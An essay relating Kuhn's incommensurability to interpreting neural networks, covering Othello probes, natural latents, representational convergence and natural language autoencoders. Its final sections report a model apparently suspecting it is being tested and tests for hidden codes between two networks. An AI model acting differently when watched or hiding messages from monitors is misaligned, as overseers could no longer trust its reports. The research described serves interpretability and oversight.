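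Sankey, in *Translation Failure Between Theories*, objects that this treats the phrase as ambiguous, like the English word "bank". In French, a river bank is a *rive* and a bank that keeps money is a *banque*, and the translation loses nothing because the two meanings are unrelated. Priestley's two uses were related, because he believed that the gas in the jar was the substance his theory described.

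Translating Priestley's terms case by case can break his arguments. He could argue that dephlogisticated air has plenty of room for phlogiston, that the gas in the jar is dephlogisticated air, and that a candle will therefore burn well in it. This is a sensible argument, given his theory. Translated case by case, it says that air without phlogiston has plenty of room for phlogiston, that the gas in the jar is oxygen, and that a candle will therefore burn well in it. The sentences about the jar are still true, but the conclusion no longer follows, so we have lost his reason for believing that the candle will burn well.

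No other single term does better. Lavoisier thought that a heat substance, which he called caloric, escapes during burning, but he held that it came out of the oxygen gas, whereas phlogiston was supposed to be an ingredient of the wood or metal that made it able to burn. Coining a new word for phlogiston would not help within Lavoisier's theory, which has no role for such an ingredient. Defining the word would also require the old notion of a "principle", a basic ingredient that gives a body its properties.

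### The historian as a bilingual

The last few paragraphs explained phlogiston in modern English, which might seem to refute Kuhn. Davidson had objected that relativists too easily describe the schemes they call untranslatable, and Putnam made a similar objection. Melogno's *Interpretación, traducción y comunicación, variedades de la inconmensurabilidad* (2020) presents Kuhn's 1983 distinction between interpreting and translating as partly an answer to both.

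Kuhn used "translation" narrowly, to mean following a manual to replace each string of words with another without changing whether the sentence is true. A historian who makes sense of an old text is instead learning a language, and readers of a good history learn some of it too. Kuhn thought Quine's linguist in the jungle was also learning a language rather than translating. A successful learner becomes bilingual but may still be unable to translate between the two languages.

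A bilingual speaker must always remember which community they are talking to. "The Sun is a planet" was true for Ptolemy's followers and is false for us, and evidence against our sentence need not count against theirs. A historian can add "phlogiston" to modern English, but only for discussing old chemistry, because using it to report a new experiment would confuse people.

This reply answers the charge of incoherence, because one can consistently explain a word at length and deny that a manual could replace it. But Davidson could respond that he never required a manual of that sort. His test is whether English speakers can state the conditions under which a foreign sentence is true, and if English has acquired the word "phlogiston", they can use it to do so. Kuhn would say that the enlarged English is really two languages kept apart. Their disagreement is then about how to count languages,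 and both would agree that people can understand the old chemistry.

Sankey's version of the thesis avoids some of this trouble. He compares only the special vocabularies of two theories, each a small part of a natural language. Lavoisier's terms can't express Priestley's, but the rest of English can describe how both sets of terms work. On this reading, incommensurability limits translation between two technical vocabularies, but doesn't show that anything is inexpressible in English as a whole.

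### Do the words still refer to the same things?

Another line of criticism focuses on reference. The philosopher Israel Scheffler argued that words with different meanings can refer to the same thing, so their users can still contradict each other. Priestley and Lavoisier could both point at the same jar of gas and disagree about what it was. Putnam supported this with a causal theory of reference. On his account, people first attach "water" to some samples, and from then on the word refers to whatever is the same kind of stuff. "Water" therefore referred to H<sub>2</sub>O in 1750, even though nobody yet knew water's chemical composition.

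Kuhn replied that H<sub>2</sub>O includes ice and steam. For chemists in 1750, he said, being liquid was essential to water, and only later did they treat solid, liquid and gas as states of a single substance. To pick out what those chemists called water, we have to say "liquid H<sub>2</sub>O". Once we need two properties, we face the old question of which properties are essential. Kuhn accepted that Putnam's account comes close to working for gold, because one property, having atomic number 79, picks out nearly everything people have called gold.

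The reply somewhat weakens a purely causal theory, but it doesn't help much with translation. The short phrase "liquid H<sub>2</sub>O" covers the right samples, but it leaves out how the older chemists organised their other substances around the difference between solids, liquids and gases. McDowell (2025) argues that we should look for the meaning of old terms in the problems that a system of kinds was developed to solve, rather than in definitions or lists of referents.

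Sankey accepts that shared reference lets us compare theories but denies that it lets us translate between them. This seems right, and it rules out the most alarming reading of Kuhn, because scientists with incommensurable vocabularies can still test their claims against each other wherever their terms refer to the same things.

Some philosophers find more continuity than this in the phlogiston case. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that the theory got part of the world's causal structure right and that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, also find substantial structural continuity between the phlogiston and oxygen theories. One reason may be that many of the old chemists' statements about processes become true modern ones if we replace "loses phlogiston"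 with "combines with oxygen" and "gains phlogiston" with "gives up oxygen". For example, "The calx gains phlogiston and becomes metal" turns into "The oxide gives up oxygen and becomes metal".

The rule fails when someone reasons about phlogiston as a substance. A metal that loses an ingredient should get lighter, but a metal that combines with oxygen gets heavier, as metals do when they form a calx. So the rule preserves much of what the old chemists said about burning and smelting, but not everything they could infer from it.

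### Black and white, mine and theirs

A much simpler puzzle of this sort came from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs. The researchers trained linear probes, which use weighted sums of the network's activations, to classify each square as black, white or empty. These probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, while more flexible, non-linear probes were wrong less than 2% of the time. The network seemed to record the board, but in a complicated form.

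In 2023, Neel Nanda fitted one linear probe to positions where Black was about to move and another to positions where White was. The direction that indicated a black disc in the first probe indicated a white disc in the second. The network represented whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then fitted linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", and in the later layers these were right more than 99% of the time. Moving an activation along the new directions changed the network's predicted moves to suit the altered board, so the network was using these categories to predict moves.

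The conversion depends only on whose turn it is:

| Player about to move | Network's category | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Theirs | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Theirs | Black |

We can write the same rule as a multiplication. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Let *m* be 1 for mine, −1 for theirs and 0 for empty, and let *c* be 1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. Then *c* = *t* × *m* and *m* = *t* × *c*, so the rule works in both directions.

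It also explains why the first linear probes struggled. Suppose a probe had to combine *t* and *m* in a weighted sum, *at* + *bm* + *d*, that was positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For the two black rows of the table, *a* + *b* + *d* and −*a* − *b* + *d* must be positive. Adding them gives 2*d*, so *d* must be positive. For the two white rows, *a* − *b* + *d* and −*a* + *b* + *d* must be negative, so *d* must also be negative, which means no choice of weights works. The probes could still get many squares right, partly because an empty square is empty in both schemes.

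The network's categories suit its task. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. This rule needs only one version if discs are classed as "mine" and "theirs", but two if they are classed as black and white. McDowell's advice to look for the problem that a system of kinds was meant to solve would have been useful here.

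Across a whole game, "black" and "mine" overlap and neither contains the other, like the two kinds of planet. Yet English speakers use both words at the same board without confusion. "Mine" describes a disc's relation to a player, so it needn't conflict with "black" as a kind of disc. Kuhn considered a similar case, Goodman's "grue", which means green or blue depending on a date. He accepted that one can translate between a vocabulary with "grue" and the ordinary one, because the colour words keep the same structure. Swapping black and white according to the turn is the same sort of change.

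So the Othello categories were not incommensurable with ours in Kuhn's sense. At worst they belonged to the mildest grade of untranslatability, in which a vocabulary lacks a single word. The researchers started with a pair of colour words, neither of which means "mine", but "the same colour as the player about to move" expresses it exactly, and English already has the word "mine".

### When no short rule converts one set into the other

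The simplest way to make the Othello case harder would be to lengthen the conversion table. The current table covers two possibilities, one for each player's turn. If a category's meaning depended on 20 separate yes-or-no facts about the input, the table would have to cover over a million combinations. A short rule might still replace it, for example if the meaning switched whenever an odd number of the facts held. Translation would be difficult if the combinations followed no pattern that shortened the list, because then only a very long description would exist. Researchers could rarely be sure they had found such a case, since the Othello board also looked complicated until someone tried a better pair of categories.

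Kuhn's work suggests another difficulty, in which the categories make sense only as a group. Suppose a network that predicts the shapes of proteins has three internal features. The first marks stretches of a protein that behave unusually near stretches marked by the second. The second marks stretches that alter the effect of the third, and the third is hard to describe without the first. Labelling them one at a time would produce three poor labels. Someone who studied all three together, with plenty of examples, might learn to use them, much as physics students learn "force" and "mass" together.

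A network might also have a category that rests on a false assumption, as "dephlogisticated air" did. If two properties always occurred together in its training data, the network could use one feature for both and draw conclusions from either property that follow only from the other. We could translate the feature differently from case to case, but this would hide the mistake, just as translating Priestley's term case by case hid his. It would be better to describe the mistake, as we can in English.

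In all these examples, people can use what the two vocabularies share to start learning the rest. Kuhn thought this was true of every human community. He held that such learning requires major overlap between the vocabularies, and he assumed that some of the overlap comes from our common biology. Networks don't have our biology. Many of them learn from human writing, which gives them a great deal in common with us, but a network trained only on measurements might share much less. We can't determine from Kuhn's historical cases how much overlap we would need to learn a network's concepts.

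Kuhn gave a reason to expect some divergence. He came to compare scientific specialities to biological species, each with a vocabulary adapted to its own problems, and he thought that more powerful tools probably required accepting imperfect communication between specialities. A network trained for one narrow task is an extreme case of such specialisation. Chalmers expects that even our words for describing such systems may have to change, with more precise categories replacing crude terms like "belief" and "desire". That would change our own taxonomy, as the platypus did.

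Mathematics may provide a test. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) proposes building communities of AI systems that develop mathematics from different concepts and under different conditions, to find out which human concepts any such community would arrive at and which are accidents of our history. Nobody has yet reported a mathematical concept from such a community that resists translation. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced with the AI model Claude in November 2026 came with some 17 million lines in Lean, a formal language that people designed, so every step is already in human terms. A mathematician could still have the whole proof in a familiar language and not understand why it works, which is the reverse of the position of Kuhn's historian, who understands a text without being able to translate it.

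## When two systems must share a concept, and evidence on whether they do

Kuhn thought people could learn a foreign vocabulary only if it overlapped heavily with their own. To measure how far a network's concepts overlap with ours, or with another network's, researchers need a way to compare them. Philosophers were arguing about whether such a comparison was possible long before modern language models existed.

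### Comparing networks by their distances

Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept is a point in the space of a network's possible activations, and that two concepts are similar if their points are close together. In 1992, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this works only within a single network. To compare positions in two spaces, we need to know that the spaces have the same dimensions, but two networks may have different numbers of units. Even if the numbers match, we would have to show that each dimension in one network means the same as some dimension in the other. This requires solving the problem of sameness of meaning, which the appeal to similarity was supposed to avoid.

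Churchland later answered that a point gets its content mainly from its position relative to the other points in its own network. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, showed how to compare such relative positions. They gave two networks the same inputs, calculated the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means the distances rise and fall exactly in step, and a correlation near 0 means they are unrelated. The method doesn't require matching up the networks' dimensions, and the networks can have different numbers of them.

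Calvo Garzon reproduces a small example from their later work. One network has a single unit and represents three things, A, B and C, as 0, 50 and 100. Another has two units and represents the same three things as (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0).

| Pair | Distance in the one-unit network | Distance in the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 42 |
| A and C | 100 | 80 |
| B and C | 50 | 58 |

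The correlation between the two columns is about 0.91, so the networks arrange the three things in a similar way, although one places them on a line and the other on a plane.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the inputs in four ways to imitate species with different sense organs. Three encodings were versions of the same light measurements, and the fourth gave only each sample's serial number in a list sorted by colour. Correlations between networks were above 0.87 when they received the same kind of input, and above 0.8 when they received different versions of the light measurements. But these versions differed less than the researchers had expected, since the distances between the raw inputs already had correlations of about 0.6 or higher.

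In a second experiment, networks with three to ten middle-layer units agreed closely when they received the same kind of input, with an average correlation of 0.93. The correlation was only about 0.3 between networks that received light measurements and networks that received serial numbers. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason. They may be right, but their evidence of agreement is strong for networks of different sizes and much weaker for networks with different kinds of input.

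### Similar in what respect?

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore replied that the measure compares neural states, not meanings. Suppose you and I agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but you also believe that rocks are more animate than turtles. The part of your space that covers hardness, darkness and weight matches mine perfectly, yet we hardly seem to have the same concept of a rock. Inferring similar meanings from similar neural patterns requires a further argument, which Fodor and Lepore did not find in Churchland's work.

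They also doubted that similarity could replace sameness in a theory of meaning. A landscape with a hungry tiger can be very similar to one without, but it matters a great deal which one you are in. Dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats. Two things can also each resemble a third without resembling each other, because the resemblances may be in different respects. Cats resemble leopards in being felines, and leopards resemble explosions in being dangerous, but cats don't much resemble explosions.

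This is a good objection to treating a similarity score as a translation, because we can't tell from a correlation of 0.93 which cases two networks would sort differently. A high score can still be evidence that a good translation exists, just as similar street plans are evidence that two maps show the same town.

A further problem is that people know different things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people's concepts of a grandmother may reflect what each knows about their own grandmother's name, age and character. If everything a person knows helps to fix where their concepts lie, these two concepts will be far apart. Calvo Garzon pointed out that Laakso and Cottrell hadn't addressed this problem, because all their networks had learned from the same colour samples, encoded differently.

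His claim that the measure allows rival mappings between networks rests on a thought experiment. One network learns English sentences about white rabbits and white cats, and another learns sentences about white 99% undetached rabbit parts and white 99% undetached cat parts. "White" combines with the nouns in the same way in both. He therefore expected the two networks' patterns to be equally good matches for those of a network trained on the foreign language.

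### A theorem about shared concepts

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one agent can be certain that its concept is recoverable from another agent's concepts, whatever those are. They treated a concept as a latent variable, a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the observations. They started from a problem they credit to Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures.

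Alice and Bob each have a model that assigns probabilities to two observable things, *X* and *Y*. These could be the detailed states of two well-separated samples of gas in one container that has settled to an even temperature. The theorem uses three conditions:

1. Alice and Bob agree on observables if they assign the same probability to every combination of values of *X* and *Y*.
2. A latent *M* mediates between *X* and *Y* if they are independent once we know *M*. In symbols, P(*X* = *x* and *Y* = *y* | *M* = *m*) = P(*X* = *x* | *M* = *m*) × P(*Y* = *y* | *M* = *m*), where the upright bar means "given that".
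3. A latent *R* is redundant if *X* alone determines it and *Y* alone determines it too. In symbols, *R* = *f*(*X*) = *g*(*Y*) with probability 1, for some functions *f* and *g*.

A natural latent is a latent that both mediates and is redundant. Temperature comes very close to being one. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about one gas sample from the details of the other, so it mediates. We can also work it out precisely from either sample, so it is redundant.

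The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Informally, whatever *X* and *Y* have in common must pass through the mediator, and a redundant latent is something they have in common. The exact version has a short proof if we can list the possible values of *R*:

1. Suppose *M* mediates and *R* is redundant. We pick any value *m* that *M* can take.
2. Given *M* = *m*, *X* and *Y* are independent. So *f*(*X*) and *g*(*Y*) are independent too, because each depends on only one of them.
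3. Let *p* be the probability, given *M* = *m*, that *R* has some particular value *r*. Since *f*(*X*) and *g*(*Y*) both equal *R*, each of them has the value *r* with probability *p*.
4. By independence, they both have the value *r* with probability *p* × *p*. But they always equal each other, so this probability is also just *p*. Hence *p* = *p*<sup>2</sup>, and *p* must be 0 or 1.
5. The probabilities of all the values of *R* add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1. Anyone who knows *M* therefore knows *R*.

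If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates, then his determines hers, because hers is redundant. The proof requires Alice and Bob to agree on observables because *f*(*X*) and *g*(*Y*) coincide under Alice's probabilities and must also coincide under Bob's.

The converse is also true. Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and she can recover it from any mediating latent that Bob might choose. Bob could choose *X* itself, which mediates because once we know *X*, learning *Y* adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*. Bob could instead choose *Y*, so her latent must also be a function of *Y*, which makes it redundant and therefore natural. If Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both latents mediate, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. If both are natural, each determines the other.

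### The approximate version

Real cases rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version that allows for error. They measure the error in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side comes up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the tosses are independent once we know it. The majority side is nearly redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first.

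The error in the theorem's conclusion is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, here 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So the bias almost determines the majority side. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half, because either side could be the majority.

The majority side isn't a natural latent. Even if we know that most tosses in both batches were heads, finding 900 heads in the first still suggests that the second had about 900, so the majority side doesn't mediate between them. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent, since either batch gives a good estimate of it. But if *X* and *Y* were single tosses, we couldn't estimate the bias well from either one, so it would no longer be redundant.

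### What the guarantee covers

If Alice is a person and Bob is a network, the theorem guarantees that a natural human concept can be recovered from the network's latents, but not that people can recover the network's concepts from their own. Suppose the network's latent consists of the temperature and the position of one molecule in the first gas sample. This latent still mediates, and we can read the temperature from it, but someone who knows only the temperature can't work out where the molecule is.

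We can also let the network be Alice. If one of its latents is natural, people can recover it from their own concepts, provided that those concepts mediate between the same observables and make the same predictions. A machine concept could therefore be untranslatable only if it isn't natural or an assumption fails. This narrows the possibilities, but the assumptions are demanding.

Agreement on observables fails wherever a network can predict something that people can't. A protein network that tracked a chemical regularity unknown to biologists would make different predictions from theirs, so the theorem wouldn't apply. The approximate version of the theorem doesn't cover even small disagreements, because it still assumes identical predictions. In an earlier essay, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, the same researchers said that they didn't know how to relax this assumption and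 that their first attempt hadn't worked.

In a small test in the essay, Lorell used a standard program to sort about 150 iris flowers into clusters by four measurements, and ran it twice from different starting points. The uncertainty about a flower's cluster was 1.57 bits, roughly that of a choice among three equally likely options. Knowing the cluster from one run reduced the uncertainty about the other to 0.22 bits, or 14% of the original. The two runs agreed closely, although their predictions differed slightly. This was an easy case, because both runs used the same flowers, measurements and method.

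Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same *X* and *Y*. If Alice divides a photograph of a red bicycle into patches, the colour is redundant, because each patch of the bicycle's frame reveals it. If Bob divides the same information into the colour and everything else, the colour isn't redundant for him, because only one part contains it. Wentworth is willing to assume that different agents will come to share a notion of which things are close together in space and time, which would give them a common way to divide the world. This assumption is plausible for a robot with cameras, but less clearly so for a language model, because neighbouring words in the text it receives may describe events centuries apart.

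Even when all the assumptions are true, the guarantee is modest, because it applies even if Bob's latent is the raw data. We can calculate a temperature from a complete list of molecular motions, but it would be odd to say that the list contains the concept of temperature. The function that recovers a concept may also be very complicated, and a match that depends on an unrestricted map proves little about how a network works. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect many systems to represent natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system with limited capacity benefits from using it to predict *Y* from *X*.

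It is also unclear how many human concepts are natural. The essay sketches an argument about teacups. A rigid cup keeps its shape, so its state at any moment reveals the shape. After enough random movement, the shape is also the only thing that links the cup's earlier state to its later one. The researchers acknowledge large gaps in this argument and don't offer a comparable one for words such as "polite".

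Children often learn a new word from one or a few examples, which suggests that people choose word meanings from a short list. There are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible images of a million bits each. A child who considered every way to divide them into those the word fits and those it doesn't would need 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> bits of evidence to settle on one. Children must therefore consider far fewer candidates, and adults must consider much the same ones if the two are to understand each other. This argument doesn't establish whether a network considers the same candidates.

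### Whether separately trained networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from pictures rather than text. They based this partly on comparisons between vision models and language models, using pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures closest to it in the vision model and the captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the listed pictures and captions matched. More capable models had more matches. This partly answers Calvo Garzon's complaint about Laakso and Cottrell, since a model that learned from pictures and one that learned from text have very different histories.

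Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. One cause is the number of units in a layer. For layers of *d* units compared on *n* inputs, the chance level of centred kernel alignment, a widely used similarity score, grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*. Counts of shared nearest neighbours are less vulnerable. If each item has *k* nearest neighbours among *n* − 1 others, two unrelated networks of any size will share a fraction *k*/(*n* − 1) of them on average. For ten neighbours in a set of 1,001 items, that is 1%.

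The other cause is the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer networks allow 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance results will usually be higher than the best of 144.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures. They then repeated the comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This gave a threshold *c* that chance scores rarely exceed. For a real score *s* with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or 0 if *s* is below *c*. A raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.33 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.14 if it is 0.3.

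After this correction, measures of the overall arrangement of activations largely lost their trend towards convergence. Models still agreed on near neighbours, but not on the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker kind of convergence the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Neighbours can match even when distances don't. For example, four villages at 0, 1, 3 and 7 kilometres along one road have the same nearest neighbours as four at 0, 1, 10 and 100 kilometres along another.

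Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think it is too early to abandon the idea of convergence in the overall arrangement. For LLaMA-1, a family of language models, the correction had turned a strong upward trend with model size (0.68) into a strong downward one (−0.85). They argue that this reversal can result from correcting the best match across layers, because the chance level of that match depends on how many dimensions a model effectively uses. When they instead compared fixed layers, at the middle and end of the language models, the corrected scores trended in the same direction as the original ones.

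Neighbour agreement depends on how fine the comparison is. Koepke and colleagues found that it collapses in larger test sets if the number of neighbours stays the same. Shi and colleagues explain that the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer together, so the comparison picks up finer differences. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set, agreement stayed nearly stable. Two models might both place huskies closer to wolves than to chairs, but differ on which husky is closest to a particular wolf. They could then sort most cases alike but put the boundary of a category in different places.

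### Translation without a dictionary

All these comparisons require knowing which activations in the two networks come from the same input. Quine's linguist has no such pairings, and a computer program can sometimes translate without them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, a program that translates between text encoders, which are networks that turn a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Vec2vec trains on embeddings from two encoders, without information about which ones come from the same text. It learns to convert both kinds into a shared space, where the two embeddings of any one text end up very close together.

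In one test, the researchers translated embeddings of 65,536 texts in batches of 8,192. For each translation, they ranked the texts in the batch by how close their true embeddings were to it. A rank of 1 means the right text was closest. Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | Right text ranked first | Average rank of the right text | Cosine similarity to the right embedding |
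|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2vec | 99% | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points | 0% | 2,774 | 0.70 |
| No translation | 0% | 4,169 | −0.03 |

Guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096, so the untranslated embeddings were useless. Optimal transport did only somewhat better, although its cosine similarity was close to vec2vec's. This illustrates Fodor and Lepore's point that two things can be very similar and still differ in the way that matters.

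A method like this can succeed only if the two sets of points have similar shapes and there is only one good way to lay one over the other. A symmetrical shape, like the cycle of the weekdays, would allow several. The shapes for this pair of encoders were evidently irregular enough to avoid that problem. But the conditions were favourable, because both networks were text encoders and the training and test texts came from the same collection. We can't assume that the method would work between a language model and a network that had learned only from chemical measurements.

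Vec2vec also matches only whole texts, so its success doesn't count against the inscrutability of reference, which concerns single words.

### Agreement among networks and agreement with people

Pierucci and colleagues point out that separately trained networks could converge on a distinction that no person can describe. Networks often have similar designs, training methods and data, which they don't share with us. If most wolf photographs on the internet had snow in them, many classifiers might learn to respond to snow. They would label the same pictures "wolf", but people would disagree with their choices.

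We have more reason to expect a network to group things as we do if it learns from human language or human labels. In Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, the networks' internal patterns grouped colours much as people do, although the raw light measurements did not. They also mention NETtalk, an earlier network that learned to pronounce English text. Its internal patterns put the hard "c" sound close to "k" and separated vowels from consonants. But people had trained these networks to produce colour names or speech sounds, so the networks' success may have depended on learning something like our categories.

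Researchers also compare networks with brains. They show both the same pictures and correlate the distances between the network's activations with the distances between patterns of brain activity. This method, representational similarity analysis, uses the same idea as Laakso and Cottrell's measure. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that it has produced contradictory findings about whether networks resemble primate visual systems, possibly because researchers draw mistaken conclusions about mechanisms from the scores. Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of similarity measure can greatly affect which network seems most like the brain.

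Pierucci and colleagues describe the hypothesis that features shared by separately trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses, while features peculiar to one network need not. If this is correct, convergence among networks would be some evidence that they have something in common with people, but it would not provide a description of any particular feature in words.

The wolf classifier also shows how a comparison with people could give a false match. If every wolf in the test pictures stands in snow and no other animal does, a person who recognises wolves and a network that recognises snow will sort the pictures the same way. Researchers would think to add a picture of a wolf on grass only if they already suspected the network was responding to snow.

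## Putting a model's internal states into English, and what is lost

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) was an early attempt to put a network's numbers into words. It studied the messages that pairs of networks had learned to send each other in cooperative games, such as driving two cars through a crossing when neither could see the other. The messages were lists of numbers in a code that the networks had developed during training, and nobody knew both this code and English.

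The researchers took the meaning of a message to be what a listener could infer from it about the sender's situation. For each message, they calculated the probability of each situation the sender might be in, given that message. They did the same for phrases that people had used in the same game, then translated each message as the phrase with the most similar probabilities.

The most accurate phrase isn't always the most useful. Suppose a sender has to describe a large hexagon to a listener who only has to say whether the shape is large or small. The other possible shapes are a large one with few sides and a small one with many. If the listener's language has only the words "few" and "many", then "many" is the accurate translation of "hexagon", but it also fits the small shape, so the listener may answer wrongly. Translating it as "few" guarantees the right answer, because the only shape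 with few sides is large, but misleads the listener about the shape. Andreas and colleagues preferred accuracy, and proved a limit on how much reward it can lose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a standard measure of the mismatch in probabilities is at most *D*, the expected reward falls by at most √(2*D*). With a mismatch of 0.02, it falls by at most 0.2.

In the driving game, a simulated human listener read the translated messages and guessed which of two situations the sender was in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages people wrote. The method can only choose among phrases that people already use, and it returns one even when none of them matches well.

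### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses something and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed version of an activation is a passage of English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such systems for three Claude models and several open ones.

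Each system has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. Researchers give it a fixed instruction containing a placeholder and replace the placeholder's numbers with the activation. The verbaliser then writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It estimates the original numbers from the description alone.

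The loss that training is meant to reduce is the average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², the squared distance between the activation *h* and AR(*z*), the reconstructor's guess at it from the description *z*. The researchers report results as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Suppose three activations are the single numbers 1, 2 and 6. Their mean is 3, and their squared distances from it are 4, 1 and 9, for a total of 14. If the guesses are 1, 3 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2, so the fraction explained is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86.

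Training has two stages:

1. **The warm start.** An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because the model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as input. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points and recorded the activation at each cut. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read each text and describe the features a language model would be using to predict what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to turn activations into these summaries, and the reconstructor to turn the summaries back into activations. This typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.
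2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes new descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that lead to accurate guesses. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the way it wrote after the warm start. Meanwhile, the reconstructor practises on the new descriptions, with the original activations as the correct answers.

The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the second stage raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 powerful processors.

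### What the descriptions get right and wrong

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one case, descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They could check this independently, and they later found such examples.

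The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what a model did. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, it tended to end with "rabbit". The researchers took the description of its activation at the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the results. This worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd.

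That edit might simply have made the model more likely to write the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

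The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Removing a true statement from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual statements were false.

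Statements about what a model is thinking are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These became more common when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and less common when they steered it away. The descriptions therefore seem to track something like suspicion, though the researchers warn against treating their frequency as a measure of how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

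### Why a good round trip doesn't fix the meaning

A pair of networks could reconstruct activations perfectly while using English words in the wrong senses. To see this, we can start with any trained pair and change both halves:

1. We choose a one-to-one rule *s* that turns each possible description into another. For example, *s* might exchange "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur.
2. The new verbaliser writes *s*(*z*) whenever the old one would have written *z*.
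3. The new reconstructor undoes the rule and then does what the old one did, so AR′(*s*(*z*)) = AR(*z*).
4. Every guess is the same as before, so every error is too, and the loss hasn't changed.

The new pair describes a line about a rabbit as a line about a mouse, and scores exactly as well, because a change in one place makes up for a change in another, as with Quine's compensating manuals. But here, evidence from outside the round trip would expose the swap. We could compare the description with the poem. We could also change "mouse" to "rabbit" in the description and steer with the difference, which would push the model towards writing about a mouse.

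Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, as expected, because that removes information. These results count against codes that depend on exact wording, such as one that uses the first letter of each sentence. They don't rule out a code that consistently uses one word to mean another. A reconstructor that treated "mouse" as meaning rabbit might well treat the French translation, "souris", the same way.

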